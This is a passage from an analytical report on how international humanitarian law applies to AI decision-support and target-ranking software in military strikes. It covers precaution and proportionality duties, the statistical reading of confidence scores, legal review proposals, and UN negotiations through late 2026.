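| Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Refrain if expected civilian harm would be excessive | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 |
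| Cancel or suspend if the target proves not to be military or the harm looks excessive | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Between targets offering a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Article 57(3) | 21 |
| Review new weapons, means and methods of warfare | Article 36 | None |

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it, so neither is a party. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them obligatory, still binds both. Both governments accept that it includes distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. The right-hand column gives the reading of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which published its study of customary law in 2005. American officials have criticised the study's methods.

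In 1991 the US Army said that the duty in Article 57(3) to choose, among targets offering a similar military advantage, the one least dangerous to civilians was not customary law, and that it was not mandatory anyway because it applies only "when a choice is possible". This disagreement affects which targets staff must consider when they list strike options. Suppose that bombing a railway siding with no houses near it would stop an armoured brigade for as long as bombing a fuel depot. Under Article 57(3), the staff should choose the siding. On the American view, they must still look for the least harmful way to hit the depot, but need not look for a different target.

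The duty to minimise harm still applies when expected civilian casualties are below a set threshold. With a limit of 10 expected deaths, the scoring model ranked a version of option A higher when it added seven expected deaths and raised the chance of success by two percentage points. An officer would need a strong military reason to approve that version.

The duty to cancel an attack lasts until it is too late to stop the weapon, so someone has to keep watching the target after approval and be able to reach the pilot. A planning program that closes the file once an officer clicks "approve" makes both harder.

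### A score of 0.9 and three expected deaths

Lawyers usually test a targeting decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes such a commander as trained, competent and acting in good faith on the information known at the time. In 2003, judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An officer can therefore be wrong without breaking the law, but must not ignore available information.

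Suppose the screen shows a confidence score of 0.9 that a compound is a fuel depot, and an estimate of three civilian deaths. The officer needs to know how often such a score has proved right in similar places, because depots are rare. If the program searches 1,000 walled compounds, of which 20 are depots, and it recognises 90 per cent of the depots but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other compounds, the result is:

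20 × 0.9 = 18 real depots

980 × 0.1 = 98 false alarms

18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 16%

Only about one in six flagged compounds is a depot, even though the program could fairly be called "90 per cent accurate". A second source can help a lot. Suppose drone footage shows tanker lorries at 80 per cent of the real depots and at 5 per cent of the falsely flagged compounds. About 75 per cent of the flagged compounds with lorries would then be depots. But this works only if the footage is independent of the first image. A language model's summary of that image would add no evidence, even if the screen showed it as a separate report.

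The officer should also question the casualty estimate. Three expected deaths could mean that three people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 95 per cent chance the flats are empty and a 5 per cent chance that 60 displaced people are sleeping there, which also averages three. In the second case, one recent look at the building would settle most of the doubt, so failing to look would be hard to excuse. The officer should ask for the date of the population data and the range behind the average, and whether a smaller bomb, another hour or a different aimpoint would reduce the harm.

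No treaty sets a minimum score. Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and has a similar rule for places such as houses and schools. American officials long denied that these presumptions were customary law, but in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A score could be part of that information, but an officer who doesn't know what it measures can't tell how much doubt remains.

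Relying on the system's output becomes unreasonable when the officer could easily check it and doesn't, or has reason to think it is wrong. For example, a live video feed might show washing on the balconies of a block listed as empty. The officer might also know that the system's file on a site is years old. A reasonable officer would check more when more deaths are expected or more time is available.

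Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, argues that users who cannot see that an output is unreliable cannot comply with distinction and proportionality. Under the standard, however, an officer who could not have discovered the fault may have acted reasonably. The blame then lies with those who fielded the system without adequate tests or withheld the results. The state remains responsible for the attack, although investigators may struggle to trace the error through developers, data suppliers and several headquarters.

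The law requires only feasible precautions, which a treaty on mines defines as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch accepts this but argues that an army can't use software to speed up its own attacks and then claim it had no time to check them. On this view, whether the officer with 50 ranked targets and 40 minutes took feasible precautions would depend on what the army could have done, such as assigning more reviewers or striking only ten targets that day.

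This reading of the law is persuasive but not settled. A government could reply that speed is itself a military consideration, but that argument is much stronger for a missile launcher about to fire than for a warehouse.

### Whether proportionality can become a number

Dorsey's main argument is that decision-support software encourages commanders to treat proportionality as a calculation. The law requires them to weigh civilian harm against military advantage case by case, and the two have no common unit. Casualty thresholds have already reduced part of that judgement to a number. Software extends this practice by producing estimates faster and for many more targets, and each estimate can anchor the officer's own judgement. Over time, commanders who mostly accept these estimates may lose the ability to judge without them.

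Dorsey also thinks these decisions are meant to be difficult, because lives are at stake. If she is right, making them easier has a drawback as well as improving efficiency. An officer who sees a green light next to "3" may not think to ask who lives in the flats, as they might if they had to struggle over three possible deaths.

American analysts estimated civilian deaths from weapon tables and population figures long before machine learning, and American and allied forces used casualty thresholds in the air war against Islamic State. Dorsey acknowledges this history and calls software the next step in a longer trend. She also accepts that some tools can protect civilians, citing a 2022 study of the subject by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski. A program that detects new tents beside a target, or identifies which hospital depends on a power station, gives the commander more information to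 consider.

Numerical casualty estimates also make a decision easier to check afterwards, because an investigator can measure how far an estimate of three deaths was from the actual toll, but can't do the same for a forecast of "light" casualties.

Dorsey overstates one of the technical limits when she writes that deterministic data processing "disallows any kind of uncertainty". Many programs calculate probabilities, and a designer could make one show a range of possible deaths instead of a single figure. She also gives no evidence that commanders judged proportionality better before they had such estimates. The experiments on anchoring make her worry plausible, but their participants were not officers approving strikes.

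Her argument is stronger against software that ranks whole strikes than against software that estimates deaths. A commander who reads "three expected deaths" still has to decide whether stopping a brigade for five days justifies them. If a scoring rule subtracts 0.3 points per death, that judgment is already built into the ranking, at an exchange rate found in no treaty. The reported thresholds in Gaza went further, since one Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that with a limit of 20 civilians "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. That was a failure to apply the law below a limit, which could also happen with a list on paper, but software makes it possible to repeat the failure hundreds of times a day.

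### What the proposals would change

Most proposals would add steps before or around the officer's decision. They differ greatly in what they would do for the officer with 50 targets.

| Proposal | Effect on the officer with 50 ranked targets |
|---|---|
| ICRC: legal review of software that influences how forces use weapons | Lawyers examine the ranking program before it enters service, but the officer may still have only 40 minutes |
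| Blanchard and Bruun: consider separate talks on decision support | No effect until states agree on rules |
| Human Rights Watch: moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions | The army cannot use the list as the basis for strikes |
| Human Rights Watch: no excuse for self-imposed time pressure | The army has to provide enough time or reviewers, or strike fewer targets |

**Legal review.** Article 36 requires parties to Protocol I to check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It clearly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report that its application to decision support is less clear, especially for standalone software. The ICRC would apply Article 36 to programs built into weapon platforms, as "means" of warfare, and to programs that influence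 how forces use weapons, as "methods". The ranking program at headquarters would count as a method.

The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974 and could extend the practice to decision-support software without a treaty. Reviewers could then ask what data a program used and where it fails, and could forbid some uses, such as ranking people by their phone records. But a review usually happens before the army knows where or against whom it will use the program. Human Rights Watch notes that tests give only a partial picture of how these systems fail, and that data from one war may be a poor test for another. Reviewers would also need to repeat the review after each model update.

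Besides calling for legal review, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants people to keep making the judgements the law requires, using software as one source of information. It warned in 2024 that algorithms trained on permissive targeting rules would spread death and destruction faster and more widely. An accuracy test would not detect this problem if it treated a careless army's past decisions as correct.

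Safeguards for autonomous weapons typically limit the types of target, the area and the time of operation, and let somebody switch the weapon off. None of these helps an officer discover that an entry on a target list is false. Blanchard and Bruun of SIPRI therefore look at three ways to handle decision support in international talks. States could add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would save time but either crowd the agenda or cover only the programs closest to weapons. They could set up separate talks, which would take years to agree on terms and might produce conflicting rules for systems such as the Patriot, which can work either as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. Or they could deal with it under general principles for military AI, which would probably leave out detailed safeguards.

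The two researchers recommend that states consider separate talks, but they think the evidence could justify any of the three routes. Their advice is cautious and would not change any strike soon. It is useful because it shows that a treaty on autonomous weapons could succeed completely and still not cover the 50-target list.

In June 2026 Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until armed forces met several conditions. Their systems would have to use suitable, lawfully gathered data, work at a speed and scale that users could follow, and be predictable, explainable and traceable. Armed forces would also have to ensure that life-and-death decisions were not automated in practice.

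The moratorium is the only one of these proposals that would immediately stop a staff from bombing people or buildings because of a machine's ranking. Its scope depends largely on the meaning of "basis". If a program detects a possible launcher and an analyst then builds an independent case for striking it, a government could claim that the analyst's work was the basis for the strike. If the moratorium also covered the initial detection, it would rule out much of what Maven does.

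The explainability condition could also make the halt permanent for systems whose designers cannot trace how they produce an output. Human Rights Watch might consider that the right result. A military would object that the halt could also stop tools for finding civilians near a target, since commanders use their estimates to help decide whether to attack. An exemption for software that can only block or delay a strike would answer much of this objection.

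### United Nations talks to December 2026

Countries have discussed the subject on two tracks. In the older one, a group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group discusses lethal autonomous weapons and mostly leaves out decision support.

One dispute in that group also matters for targeting software. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that most states in 2025 endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that existing law already requires such control and judgement. The United States replied that control and judgement are useful guidance for complying with the law but not legal requirements. If Austria, Pakistan and the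 ICRC are right, an officer who approves a list without exercising judgement breaks the law even if every target turns out to be military. On the American view, a lawyer would have to show that the officer neglected a specific duty, such as verification.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report set out elements for a possible agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding. Campaigners then asked the convention's review conference in November for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a protocol.

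The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan cites Reuters as saying that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel considered existing law sufficient. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked a stronger mandate. States will decide the legal form only after writing the text, and they haven't agreed to ban any type of weapon.

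The newer track covers military AI in general, including targeting software. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal talks on it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, voted against, as did Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American delegates now feared a first step towards "global governance" of the technology.

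On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had pledged in 2022 to keep people involved in decisions on using nuclear weapons.

Informal talks on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Speakers discussed Maven's use in Iran and programs that recommend courses of action. The measures they considered included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on measures but largely agreed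 that more talks would be useful.

When the Assembly's disarmament committee returned to the subject in the autumn, American delegates said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules plan to meet next at a summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Earlier summits in the series, in The Hague and Seoul, produced voluntary commitments. Human Rights Watch criticises these commitments for using vague language about "responsibility" where armed forces already have specific legal duties.

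States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus system, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The treaty could cover decision support, and it might influence suppliers and allies in countries that joined. It would not bind countries that stayed out, and the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of the earlier treaties.
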